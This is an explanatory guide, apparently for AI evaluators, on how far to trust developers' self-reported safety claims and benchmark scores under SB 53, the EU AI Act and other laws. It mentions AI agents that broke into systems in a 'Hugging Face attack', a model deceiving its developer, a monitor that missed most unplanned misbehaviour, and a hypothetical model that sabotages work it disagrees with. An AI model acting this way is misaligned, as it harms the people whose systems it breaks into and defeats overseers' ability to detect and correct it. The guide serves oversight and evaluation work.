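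Developers may redact trade secrets and details whose release would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as the reasons for redaction allow, and keep the original for five years. An investigator can later compare the two versions, so a misleading redaction is riskier than never writing the information down.

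#### Reports to the state

Large developers also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. According to Mayer Brown (2025), the incident report needs only the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. Outsiders will see even less, because the reports are exempt from the state's public records law (Kilpatrick Townsend, 2025). The office will publish anonymised annual summaries from January 2027.

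The Hugging Face attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to the state's account in Pho's *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026). Loss of control is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer is reportable only if it occurs outside a test designed to provoke deception and materially increases catastrophic risk. A developer can therefore have a serious incident and truthfully say it had nothing to report.

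OpenAI disclosed the attack anyway and in August asked California to extend the law to models in training or evaluation. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, calls the company's proposed definition of a serious incident narrow. It covers conduct that could breach another company's security and expose that company's confidential information. Agents that broke into only OpenAI's own systems would apparently not count.

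According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, legislators weakened the bill before it passed. They limited some types of incident to those that cause actual harm, added the good-faith exception, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million and dropped independent audits. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend the general approach, which leaves companies to design their own safety practices and produces evidence for later laws, but they accept that California needs stronger outside assessment and more information about serious incidents.

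California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* allows only the Attorney General to sue for SB 53's penalties. Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI under the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law instead, so evaluators will learn little from the case about how courts interpret SB 53's rules.

#### Whistleblowers

Employees can make detection much more likely. Suppose 20 people know that a statement is false and each has an independent 5% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does so is

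1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

If only three of them dare to report, it falls to 14%. SB 53 bans retaliation against "covered employees", lets them sue, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* explains that once an employee shows a violation, the company must prove that it had independent, legitimate reasons for its conduct.

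California's AI law protects whistleblowers only if their job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in another role who sees a false claim may have to rely on other employment laws. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises late amendments for narrowing eligibility and weakening safeguards. Evaluators should therefore be careful about treating a lack of complaints as evidence that a developer's report is true.

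### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU gives its regulator more power to check. Every company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must publish a summary of the model's training content and keep technical documentation, which the European Commission's AI Office can demand. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk". The developer of such a model must test it, including with simulated attacks, and must reduce the risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office.

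Developers can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Around the time of release, those that sign its safety chapter send the AI Office a Model Report describing the model, the tests and the reasons for accepting the remaining risk. The code also requires independent outside evaluation, although in practice the evaluators may be able to do little more than query the model.

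The code has two main exceptions to its requirement for outside evaluation. One applies if the new model is similarly safe to, or safer than, a model that has already been through the process. The other applies if the developer looked early for qualified evaluators and could not find any. Both are sensible, but the developer makes the initial judgement of similarity and controls how attractive the job is to evaluators. If a developer reports no outside evaluation, it is worth asking which exception it used and what evidence it gave the AI Office.

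Signatories do not give the public the full Model Report, and they publish a summary only where it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. If a developer tells the public one thing and the AI Office another, there is still a record of the contradiction, so it is useful for an evaluator to ask whether a public claim also appears in the Model Report.

The Commission can demand further information, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so. It can fine a company for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a formal request, even if the company was only negligent. A written answer to such a request therefore deserves more weight than the same statement in a report under SB 53. Meta declined to sign the code, but the Act still applies to it. The Commission's power to fine these developers began only on 2 August 2026, so it is too early to tell how the Commission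 will use it.

### New York's amended RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act will take effect on 1 January 2027, so the state has not yet enforced it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that made it similar to SB 53. The amendments also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

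Large developers will have to publish their safety frameworks and report incidents to the state within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. The Attorney General will be able to sue over missing reports and false statements. The most useful addition is a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services that will assess large developers and report every year. If the office employs people who can recognise a misleading risk assessment, it could deter false statements more effectively than the threefold increase in the fine for repeat offences.

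KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) describes Senate Bill 315, a 2026 Illinois law, as the first in the US to require third-party safety auditors.

### Consumer protection

Laws against deceiving customers apply to AI companies without a special definition of a frontier model or a safety incident. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, alleging among other things that it falsely assured users ChatGPT was safe. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the state is seeking up to $10,000 per violation. At least eight states were already suing OpenAI over ChatGPT when California also sued in November.

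California's penalty of $2,500 per violation can add up to a large sum if a court counts many violations. In 2022, a California appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh. At $1,250 per violation, that total implies roughly 240,000 violations. A false claim repeated in thousands of customer communications can therefore cost an AI developer far more than one made in a single safety report, although the developer would dispute any such count.

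A 2025 US Federal Trade Commission case is closer to a dispute over a benchmark. The agency alleged that a small company, Workado, had advertised its AI-text detector as 98% accurate when independent testing found it was 53% accurate on general text. The settlement barred Workado from making such claims without reliable evidence. It included no fine, so it probably did more to show other companies that they need evidence for the specific figures they advertise than to make lying unprofitable.

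Specific claims are also easier to test in court. Bonta's complaint says OpenAI assured the public it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, but learned of the Hugging Face attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. A court can use logs and staff testimony to check whether that is true.

### Companies that sell shares

Anthropic filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. Under the US Securities Act of 1933, investors in such an offering can recover losses if the registration statement, the main document a company files with the regulator, contains a materially false statement or omits a material fact. They don't have to prove the company meant to deceive them.

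Suppose a company sells $10 billion of shares, which lose 20% of their value when a false statement in the filing comes to light. The company could be liable for up to $2 billion. With a 10% chance of detection, that liability would outweigh a gain of up to $200 million from the false statement, whereas SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million would outweigh a gain of only up to $100,000. A precise statement about revenue, an incident or the pace of research therefore deserves more weight in Anthropic's filing than in a launch post.

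Some parts of a filing deserve much less weight. Courts tend to dismiss vague optimism as something no sensible investor would rely on, and a false safety claim can create liability under securities law only if it would matter to investors. Companies list nearly every risk they can imagine because a warning helps protect them from lawsuits, so a warning that models "may behave unexpectedly" is weak evidence that they do. Securities law also restricts promotion around an offering, so a company may have an innocent reason to say less than usual.

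### The push for independent verification

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the US House of Representatives on 23 July 2026 but not enacted, would require audits as well as disclosure. The largest developers would have to publish information about their models, write plans for severe risks, report incidents and submit to review by independent verification organisations. In September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the bill was with the Energy and Commerce Committee and that its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November.

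Supporters argue that a fixed set of tests would soon be out of date. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, likes that the bill would license competing verifiers and let the government revoke a licence if a verifier's work failed in practice. But it wants the government to be able to act before a catastrophe is imminent. Competition could improve the tests, but it could also let developers shop for a lenient verifier. The outcome depends largely on how readily the government would revoke a licence.

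Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the bill a meaningful step but argues that it lacks truly independent verification and records made as events happen. These records matter because an auditor who arrives months later can't recover a test log that nobody kept, and a company can write an explanation afterwards to fit whatever it did.

OpenAI supports mandatory audits but has not endorsed the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. This support is mildly against its interest because audits could expose its mistakes, but a large company can also afford audits more easily than a small rival can. The office of Lori Trahan, the bill's co-sponsor, told Saxena that the bill would also bring the California, New York and Illinois frontier safety laws under federal control. A weak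 federal verifier could therefore leave evaluators with less reliable information than the states would have required.

Anthropic had meanwhile been circulating its own draft, which Politico published in October. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* reports that evaluators would not need a licence, and that the government could block a model only by persuading a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Dropping the licence would let new evaluators start quickly but would remove an easy way to exclude bad ones. The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic called the wording of that provision "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

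Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026. From 2029, anyone who audits compliance with the state's AI laws must register, avoid conflicts of interest and keep reports for at least ten years. The audits remain voluntary, but having one can reduce a company's legal liability. An evaluator should ask whether a company commissioned an audit to find problems or to protect itself legally.

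In November, Newsom published recommendations to make independent testing mandatory throughout training, development and deployment, and to widen incident reporting. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) adds that the state could order the emergency shutdown of a dangerous model. These are proposals, so evaluators shouldn't yet assume that anyone has done the testing.

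### Voluntary reporting standards

Where the law requires only a summary, a voluntary standard can specify the details. STREAM, the standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, draws on consultation with 23 experts from government, academia, civil society and AI companies, and includes a three-page template. Evaluators can use it as a checklist even if the developer has never promised to follow it. In that case, a blank entry shows which condition is missing but doesn't mean the developer has broken a promise.

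Studies in 2025 found that companies keep voluntary promises unevenly. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on public evidence. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The average score in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a university-led rating of what developers disclose, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. The researchers had also changed the criteria, so greater secrecy may not explain the whole fall.

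These studies measure what companies publish, not whether it is true. In 2026, Reuel and colleagues found that developers left out basic settings needed to repeat their tests, so the problem also affects ordinary scores. A report that follows a standard such as STREAM is easier to check, but it deserves only a little extra weight until somebody checks it, because a dishonest developer can also follow the standard's format.

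Penalties for false statements can also discourage voluntary disclosure. A reader's comment on the LessWrong post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argues that the law gives companies a reason to avoid discussing catastrophic risk at all. The law's good-faith exception should weaken that incentive. Even so, caution about liability is a plausible innocent reason for a company to say nothing about a subject the law leaves optional, though it is a much weaker excuse for omitting something the law requires.

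### When a required item is missing

A missing item is easier to detect than a false one, because anyone can check a report against the law's requirements. SB 53 sets the same maximum fine for both, so a developer that expects outsiders to read its report closely may find it safer to include a vague or misleading entry than to leave the item out. Evaluators should therefore check the quality of the entries as well as look for missing ones.

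Before drawing any conclusion from a missing disclosure, the evaluator should confirm that the law covers this developer and model, that the deadline has passed, and that the item is not in another document. The evaluator should then ask the developer for the item and record the answer.

| What the evaluator finds | Reasonable response |
|---|---|
| The developer redacted the item and explained why | Treat the claim as unchecked and ask whether an auditor or regulator saw it |
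| The developer omitted only items likely to look bad | Assume an unfavourable result |
| The developer omitted a whole category, whatever the likely results | Suspect neglect and treat the risk as unassessed |
| The developer supplied the item after a complaint | Use it, but ask for records from before the complaint |

OpenAI's 2026 system cards are an example. In May, the company published the framework that SB 53 requires and said it would give each new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reports that the company's three major releases since then, including GPT-6 Astra, came with no tiers. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accuses OpenAI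 of breaking the law at least three times. OpenAI says it is confident that it complies and that its older Preparedness Framework remains the basis of its safety work.

If a court found three violations, the maximum fine would be $3 million. OpenAI seems more likely to have left out the tiers through neglect, or because it believed the older framework was enough, than to hide bad news about cyberattacks. It did publish Astra's cyber rating under the older framework, and that rating was the worst available.

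Loss of control is different, because the Midas Project says the older framework has no assessment of it. The missing tier is therefore a gap in the evidence, but it does not prove that Astra would have received a bad tier. An evaluator should record that OpenAI has published no tier for this risk, ask OpenAI for any assessment it made before release, and give less weight to the rest of the framework until OpenAI shows that it is following the framework.

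## Setting the weight and writing it down

After the tests, questions and audits, an evaluator may have a score of 90 reported by the developer, a score of 84 from an independent run, and the developer's statement that it found no dangerous behaviour. To reach a conclusion that somebody can act on, the evaluator has to decide how much the developer's claims should count. Evaluators can exclude self-reports, accept them with a label, discount them all by a fixed amount, or weigh each one by the evidence for it.

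### Four policies

The testing company Artificial Analysis excludes developers' self-reports from its rankings. According to its *Capability Indexes Methodology*, it runs every component benchmark itself. In an interview, Latent Space's *Artificial Analysis* (2026), one of its founders explains that developers all prompt their models differently. His example is Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which needed 32 worked examples per topic to beat GPT-4 on the knowledge test MMLU. The company also tests models through accounts that developers can't recognise, in case a developer has given it a better model than customers get. It says nobody pays to appear on its public site, though it sells private benchmarking to AI companies.

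Excluding developers' own reports is the right policy for a public ranking, because a ranking needs like-for-like scores and exclusion stops developers from improving their place by exaggerating. But the exclusion is seldom complete. For example, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, Artificial Analysis uses the randomness setting a developer recommends and the answer-length limit the developer discloses.

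Independent scores can also be wrong. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis raised the time limit for grading one coding benchmark from 60 to 300 seconds, because the shorter limit had been failing correct but slow code. Epoch AI considers faults at model-hosting services the biggest source of evaluation errors, especially for new models. A developer's score can expose such a fault, which is why CAISI starts by reproducing one or two developer scores. Excluding developers' reports also leaves an evaluator unable to say anything about unreleased models, rare behaviour and most incidents.

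Labelling results by source keeps all the information. Reuel and colleagues' system marks each result as coming from the developer, a third party or a collaboration, and gives no grades. All the policy specialists they interviewed had raised the question of who reported a result. CAISI prints developers' claims in a separate row with its own comment. In its comment on GLM-5.2, CAISI accepted that Z.ai probably had the strongest open-weight coding model but disputed its comparison with Claude Opus. A single verdict on Z.ai's general honesty would have hidden that difference.

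Even with a label, each reader must still work out how much to believe. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), which relies entirely on published scores, says its verification ratings make the bias trackable but do not resolve it. Medical researchers have the same difficulty. They routinely sort studies into low and high risk of bias, but *Bayesian workflow for bias-adjustment model in meta-analysis* describes this sorting as only a preliminary step.

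A fixed discount, such as 3 points off every developer's score, is quick and predictable and leaves no room for favouritism. There is some evidence that the typical error is in the developer's favour. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) tested embedding models, which turn text into numbers for uses such as search, with many plausible prompts. Most of the published scores were above the median score in these tests. The developers may not have intended this, as they may simply have reported the prompt that worked best during development.

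Fixed corrections work well when the evaluator knows the size of the fault. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* reports that the first version of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath had errors in 43% of the problems in its three easier tiers, so Epoch AI's index of model capability treats 57% as full marks. A raw score of 28.5% therefore counts as 50%. But nobody knows how much a particular developer has exaggerated. A 3-point discount makes an honest score 3 points too low and leaves a score inflated by 10 points still 7 points too high. Once developers expect the discount, even the honest ones have a reason to inflate their scores by 3 points. On tests of dangerous abilities, where developers prefer low scores, the evaluator would have to add points instead of subtracting them.

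Weighing each report lets evaluators use all the evidence without treating it as equally good. Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2009), a different team from the one that studied antidepressant trials, argue in *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis* that a minimum standard for including studies draws an arbitrary line and may discard valuable evidence. Strict standards can leave very little evidence. In *A Review of Methods for Research Synthesis*, Villner and Bottai (2025) cite a finding about the Cochrane database, a large collection of medical reviews, that 75% of analyses using a common averaging method included fewer than five studies. Weighing takes more time than the other policies and depends on judgements that others can dispute.

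Many evaluators mix the policies. Epoch AI's index draws on 59 benchmarks. Epoch AI runs 13, takes 32 from outside leaderboards and uses developers' own scores for 14, mostly older tests on which new models no longer compete. Epoch AI acknowledges in its *FAQ* that developers may publish only their best results, and relies on the other two sources to dilute the effect because their results are published whatever the outcome. But the index takes each model's highest score across settings, which adds some selection of its own.

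Government institutes mostly base their conclusions on their own tests. For example, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a joint evaluation of the Chinese model. The guide by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science says others' reported results can be useful for validation and context. But it doesn't cover how to interpret results or how to test a model's tendencies, so it doesn't help evaluators decide how far to believe a developer.

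| Task | Sensible policy |
|---|---|
| Publicly rank released models | Exclude self-reports from the ranking, but use them to check the setup |
| Maintain a database for many kinds of reader | Include self-reports with a label |
| Choose a shortlist from dozens of models | Apply a fixed discount against the developer's interest |
| Make an important decision about one model | Weigh each report by the evidence |

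### Combining two scores

Suppose the developer's score of 90 has a standard error of 2 and the independent score of 84 has a standard error of 3. The independent run may be unlucky, but the evaluator has no reason to think it leans either way. The developer's score has an extra source of error:

developer's score = true score + bias + chance error

The evaluator thinks the developer's bias is probably about 1 point upwards, with a standard deviation of 3 points to reflect uncertainty. The 1 point comes from Epoch AI's comparison on a simple science test, and the 3 is a judgement, set wide enough to allow for a much larger exaggeration.

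The report alone therefore suggests a true score of 90 − 1 = 89. Its uncertainty has two independent parts, the chance error and the doubt about the bias. Their variances, which are the squares of the standard deviations, add up to

2² + 3² = 13

The variance of the independent score is 3² = 9.

If the evaluator gives the developer's adjusted score a weight of w and the independent score the remaining 1 − w, the variance of the average is

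13w² + 9(1 − w)²

The best weight makes this as small as possible. Setting the derivative to zero gives 26w = 18(1 − w), so w = 9/22, or about 41%. The combined estimate is

(9/22) × 89 + (13/22) × 84 ≈ 86.0

and its standard error is

√(13 × 9 / 22) ≈ 2.3

For any two scores, let D be the developer's score, b its assumed bias and V the sum of its two variances. Let I be the independent score and U its variance. Then

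estimate = [U × (D − b) + V × I] / (U + V)

standard error = √(U × V / (U + V))

If the evaluator had taken the developer's report at face value, the estimate would have been 88.2 with a standard error of 1.7. The adjustment lowers the estimate by about 2 points and makes it about 40% less precise.

Turner and colleagues developed this kind of average to combine medical studies of uneven quality. Their full version also allows for unexplained differences between studies, which an evaluator can't estimate from only two scores. They tried the method on studies of anti-D, an injection given to pregnant women with Rhesus-negative blood to protect their later babies. An official British review had found 11 relevant studies but based its main conclusions on the two it considered most relevant.

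Turner and colleagues used eight studies, only one of which was a randomised trial. For each study, they filled in a checklist of possible flaws and asked experts to judge how far each flaw might have shifted the result. The adjustment made the estimated benefit about 10% larger and nearly tripled the variance, so the standard error rose by about 70%. Adjusting for bias usually makes an estimate less certain, but it does not always make the treatment look worse.

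Their method for finding biases also works for AI tests. They imagine a perfect version of each study, then ask how the real study differed from it and how the perfect version differs from what the reader wants to know. If a developer reports the best of five runs, the published score differs from the score a perfect run of the same test would give. If a bank wants a model to handle customer complaints and the test consists of puzzles, even a perfect run would leave much of the bank's question unanswered.

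The method does not correct for results that were never published. Turner and colleagues say analysts should deal with selective publication before adjusting the studies they have.

### Changing the assumed bias

| Treatment of the developer's 90 | Assumed bias | Standard deviation of the bias | Combined estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taken at face value | 0 | 0 | 88.2 | 1.7 |
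| Fixed discount | 3 | 0 | 86.1 | 1.7 |
| Worked example | 1 | 3 | 86.0 | 2.3 |
| Developer that usually exaggerates | 3 | 3 | 85.2 | 2.3 |
| Developer with almost no record | 1 | 6 | 84.9 | 2.7 |
| Long task in the developer's own harness | 7 | 4 | 83.7 | 2.5 |
| Excluded | – | – | 84.0 | 3.0 |

The fixed discount gives nearly the same estimate as the worked example but makes it look more precise than it is. Doubling the uncertainty about the developer's upward bias from 3 to 6 points moves the estimate about as much as raising the bias from 1 point to nearly 4. Evaluators should therefore think as hard about how uncertain they are about the bias as about how large it is.

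On long tasks, outside scores are often 5 to 10 points lower than developers' own, so a developer's score of 90 suggests a true score of about 83, slightly below the independent score of 84. The evaluator should therefore have expected the 6-point gap between the two published scores.

The formula will average any two scores, even ones that shouldn't be combined. Anthropic reported 65% on the science test GPQA Diamond for the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet it released in October 2024. Epoch AI measured 55% across 16 runs, with a standard error of 3 points, and attributes the gap to different settings. An average of around 58% might describe neither setup, so a buyer would do better to find out which settings it will use and rely on the score measured with those settings.

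As a rough check, the evaluator can compare the gap, after subtracting the assumed bias, with √(U + V). In the worked example, the gap is 5 points and √(9 + 13) is about 4.7, so the two scores are compatible. If the gap is more than twice √(U + V), the evaluator should look for a difference in harness or model version before averaging.

The method also assumes that the bias is the same size at every level of performance. This assumption fails near the top of a 100-point scale, because a developer can't exaggerate a true score of 99 by 3 points.

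### When a developer reports that it found nothing

A statement about behaviour is often yes or no, so the evaluator needs a probability instead of an average. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous tendency, such as sabotaging work it disagrees with. Suppose also that the developer reports "none found" 99% of the time if the model lacks the tendency, raising a false alarm the other 1%, and misses it or fails to report it half the time if the model has it.

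The arithmetic is easiest with 1,000 such models, of which 100 have the tendency and 900 don't.

| | Models with the tendency | Models without it | Share with the tendency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer reports "none found" | 50 | 891 | 50 / 941 ≈ 5.3% |
| Developer reports finding it | 50 | 9 | 50 / 59 ≈ 85% |

A report of "none found" therefore lowers the chance from 10% to about 5.3%. That is a modest change, though many readers would treat such a report as conclusive. A report that the developer did find the tendency raises the chance to about 85%.

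If stronger checks meant that the developer missed or withheld a real tendency only one time in ten, "none found" would come from 10 models with the tendency and 891 without it. The chance would fall to

10 / 901 ≈ 1.1%

One half is a reasonable starting estimate of the chance that a developer's tests would miss a type of misbehaviour nobody has planned for, since OpenAI's monitor missed more than half of such cases. A lower figure is reasonable if the developer has shown that its tests catch this tendency, for example by running them on a model trained to have it.

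A real problem can go unreported because the developer's tests miss it or because the developer withholds the finding. Suppose that the tests would find a real problem two times in three, and that the developer would publish three out of four such findings. The chance that a real problem is both found and published is then one half (2/3 × 3/4), which leaves a one-half chance that it is missed or withheld.

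| Tests that would find it | Findings the developer would publish | Chance of the tendency after "none found" |
|---|---|---|
| 67% | 75% | 5.3% |
| 67% | 100% | 3.6% |
| 95% | 75% | 3.1% |
| 95% | 95% | 1.1% |

An evaluator needs evidence on both before treating "none found" as strong reassurance. A spot check that finds no errors in a few claims provides far less evidence than that.

The 85% figure also depends on the assumed false-alarm rate. If developers raised false alarms about 5% of harmless models instead of 1%, the nine false alarms would become 45, and a report of the tendency would raise the chance that the model has it to only 53%. Evaluators therefore have reason to ask whether the developer reproduced the behaviour and ruled out a fault in the test.

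### Why three reports may count as one

A developer may say "none found" in a system card, a risk report and a launch post. If all three documents describe the same test, the second and third add no evidence, and the estimate should fall from 10% to 5.3%, just as it would after one report. If the evaluator instead treated them as three independent findings, each with a 50% chance of missing a real tendency, the chance that all three missed it would be one in eight, and the estimate would drop too far, to about 1.4%.

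Separate tests can share a weakness if the same staff wrote them, the same monitor graded them, or the same managers decided what to publish. If 30% of real tendencies fall into a blind spot common to all the developer's tests, no number of clean results from those tests could bring the chance that a tendency exists much below 3%. One test by a different team without that blind spot would be worth more than ten further tests by the developer.

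Scores have the same problem. Suppose a developer publishes five scores, each with a standard error of 2 and an uncertain bias with a standard deviation of 3. If the biases were independent, the average would have a standard error of

√((4 + 9) / 5) ≈ 1.6

If the same habit, such as choosing the best prompt, affects all five scores equally, the standard error is

√(4 / 5 + 9) ≈ 3.1

and further scores will never bring it below 3.

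Developers often take scores for rival models from earlier reports, so a figure that appears in four documents may come from a single run. For the Mistral 7B report, by contrast, the developer reran every comparison model with its own software, according to *The novelty exposed*. Those figures were new measurements, although they all came from one company.

Benchmarks overlap too. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) found that 79 of the 148 columns in a table of scores belonged to 24 benchmark families with more than one listing. It also notes that a popular leaderboard averages benchmarks that share a question, so one answer can count twice. An evaluator should trace each claim to the run or investigation that produced it, and count those rather than the claims.

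An independent run may also use the same questions as the developer's, so that luck in choosing them affects both scores. In the worked example, if this shared luck had a variance of 2, the combined estimate would barely change, at 85.9, but its standard error would rise from 2.3 to 2.5.

### Allowing a margin

A best estimate doesn't say what to do, because one kind of mistake may be much worse than the other. Suppose that delaying a model to fix a suspected tendency would cost $10 million, that releasing it with the tendency would cause $500 million of harm, and that the delay would prevent the harm. Releasing the model makes sense only if the chance of the tendency is below

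$10 million / $500 million = 2%

At 5.3% the expected harm is about $27 million, so the developer should delay. At 1.1% it is about $5.5 million, so release is the better choice. The model is very probably safe in both cases and the developer has said the same thing, but better checks change the decision. If the possible harm were $5 billion, the limit would be 0.2%, and even the stronger "none found" would not be enough to justify release.

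Irreversible mistakes call for a larger margin. A developer can withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers, but it can't recall parameters that people have already downloaded. CAISI also warns that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get round its safeguards, however strong they are. A developer that waits can still release the model later and may learn something in the meantime. The calculation above omits that benefit, since it treats release and delay as a one-off choice between two losses.

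Scores need a margin as well. Suppose a buyer needs a true score of at least 85. The combined estimate of 86.0 is high enough, but with a standard error of 2.3 there is still about a one-in-three chance that the true score is below 85. That may be acceptable for a monthly subscription. A hospital that is about to rebuild its systems around the model might instead use a figure that the true score has a 95% chance of exceeding:

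86.0 − 1.645 × 2.3 ≈ 82

On that basis the hospital should ask for more evidence or choose another model.

Too large a margin keeps useful products from people and penalizes developers for uncertainty that no one could have removed. Evaluators should choose the margin before seeing the results and tell the developer which evidence would reduce it. This gives a developer with a good model a reason to allow deeper access.

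### Are these numbers invented?

Some of the numbers are guesses, because nobody has measured how often AI developers miss or withhold a dangerous tendency. A sceptic could say that the formulas only make a guess look scientific. That objection is strongest when an evaluator reports "5.3%" as if it were a measured rate. "About 5%" or "roughly one in twenty" would be more honest.

An evaluator who refuses to put a number on the bias in a developer's score still makes an assumption about it. Taking the score at face value assumes the bias is exactly zero, and excluding the score is equivalent to assuming the bias could be any size. *New Report*, from NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, warns that common ways of analysing benchmark results may rely on implicit assumptions or fail to quantify uncertainty accurately. Writing an assumption down at least lets others challenge it.

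The evaluator can then test how much each guess matters. If the initial chance of the dangerous tendency were 2% instead of 10%, a report of "none found" would lower it to 1%. If it were 30%, the same report would lower it to about 18%. A single figure would mislead because the answer depends heavily on the starting point.

The report's effect varies less. In all three cases, "none found" roughly halves the odds that the tendency is real, because that result is about half as likely if the tendency is real as if it is not. An evaluator can publish that ratio and let readers apply it to their own starting odds.

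The exact figures matter only if the decision changes across reasonable assumptions. When it does, the evaluator has learned which fact to investigate next. In the release example, lowering the assumed rate of missed or withheld problems from one in two to one in ten brought the chance below the 2% limit, so the developer's tests and disclosure would be worth investigating further.

Evaluators may also adjust the assumptions until they get the answer they want. They can reduce this risk by writing down the assumed bias before they see the developer's score and by having two people choose it separately.

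Better data should gradually replace the guesses, and medicine is further along in this. *Adjusting trial results for biases in meta‐analysis* describes a study of 228 medical analyses, which suggested that problems with randomisation and blinding exaggerate a treatment's effect by about 10% on average. AI evaluators could build a similar record by noting each assumption and comparing it with later independent results.

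### Writing the conclusion

ISED, the Canadian government's innovation department, recommends in *What information should AI evaluators share?* that evaluators state the purpose of a test, its method, the model's version and settings, the uncertainty and limits of the results, and any conflicts of interest. It accepts that evaluators may have to keep dangerous details from the public while sharing them with trusted bodies or the developer.

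When part of the evidence is a self-report, evaluators should also say which statements rest on the developer's word, whether the developer removed anything, and what new evidence would change the result. They should put these details in the same paragraph as the conclusion, because readers often copy a conclusion without its footnotes.

The example below uses the figures from this section. A hypothetical company is deciding whether to use a model called Model X to write software, and it needs a score of at least 85%.

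> We estimate that Model X would score about 86% on this coding test with the settings we plan to use, and probably between 81% and 91%. Our own run gave 84%. The developer reported 90%, which we lowered by 1 point for likely exaggeration and gave about 40% of the weight. We think there is roughly a 5% chance that the model sabotages work it disagrees with. We started from our own guess of 10% and lowered it only because the developer says it found no sabotage. We could not see its test records, and it removed the description of its method from our copy. Its system card and risk report describe the same test, so we counted them once. We recommend Model X for code that our engineers review before use, and we advise against letting it change live systems unsupervised. A second independent run at 80% would bring our estimate below the 85% we need. If an outside tester confirmed that the developer's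 checks would catch and disclose nine out of ten real cases, we would lower the chance of sabotage to about 1% and reconsider unsupervised use. If the developer reported that it had found sabotage, we would raise the chance to about 85% and stop using the model. This conclusion covers only the version we tested on 12 October and lapses if the developer changes it. The developer gave us free use of the model for the test, and we have no other financial ties to the developer.
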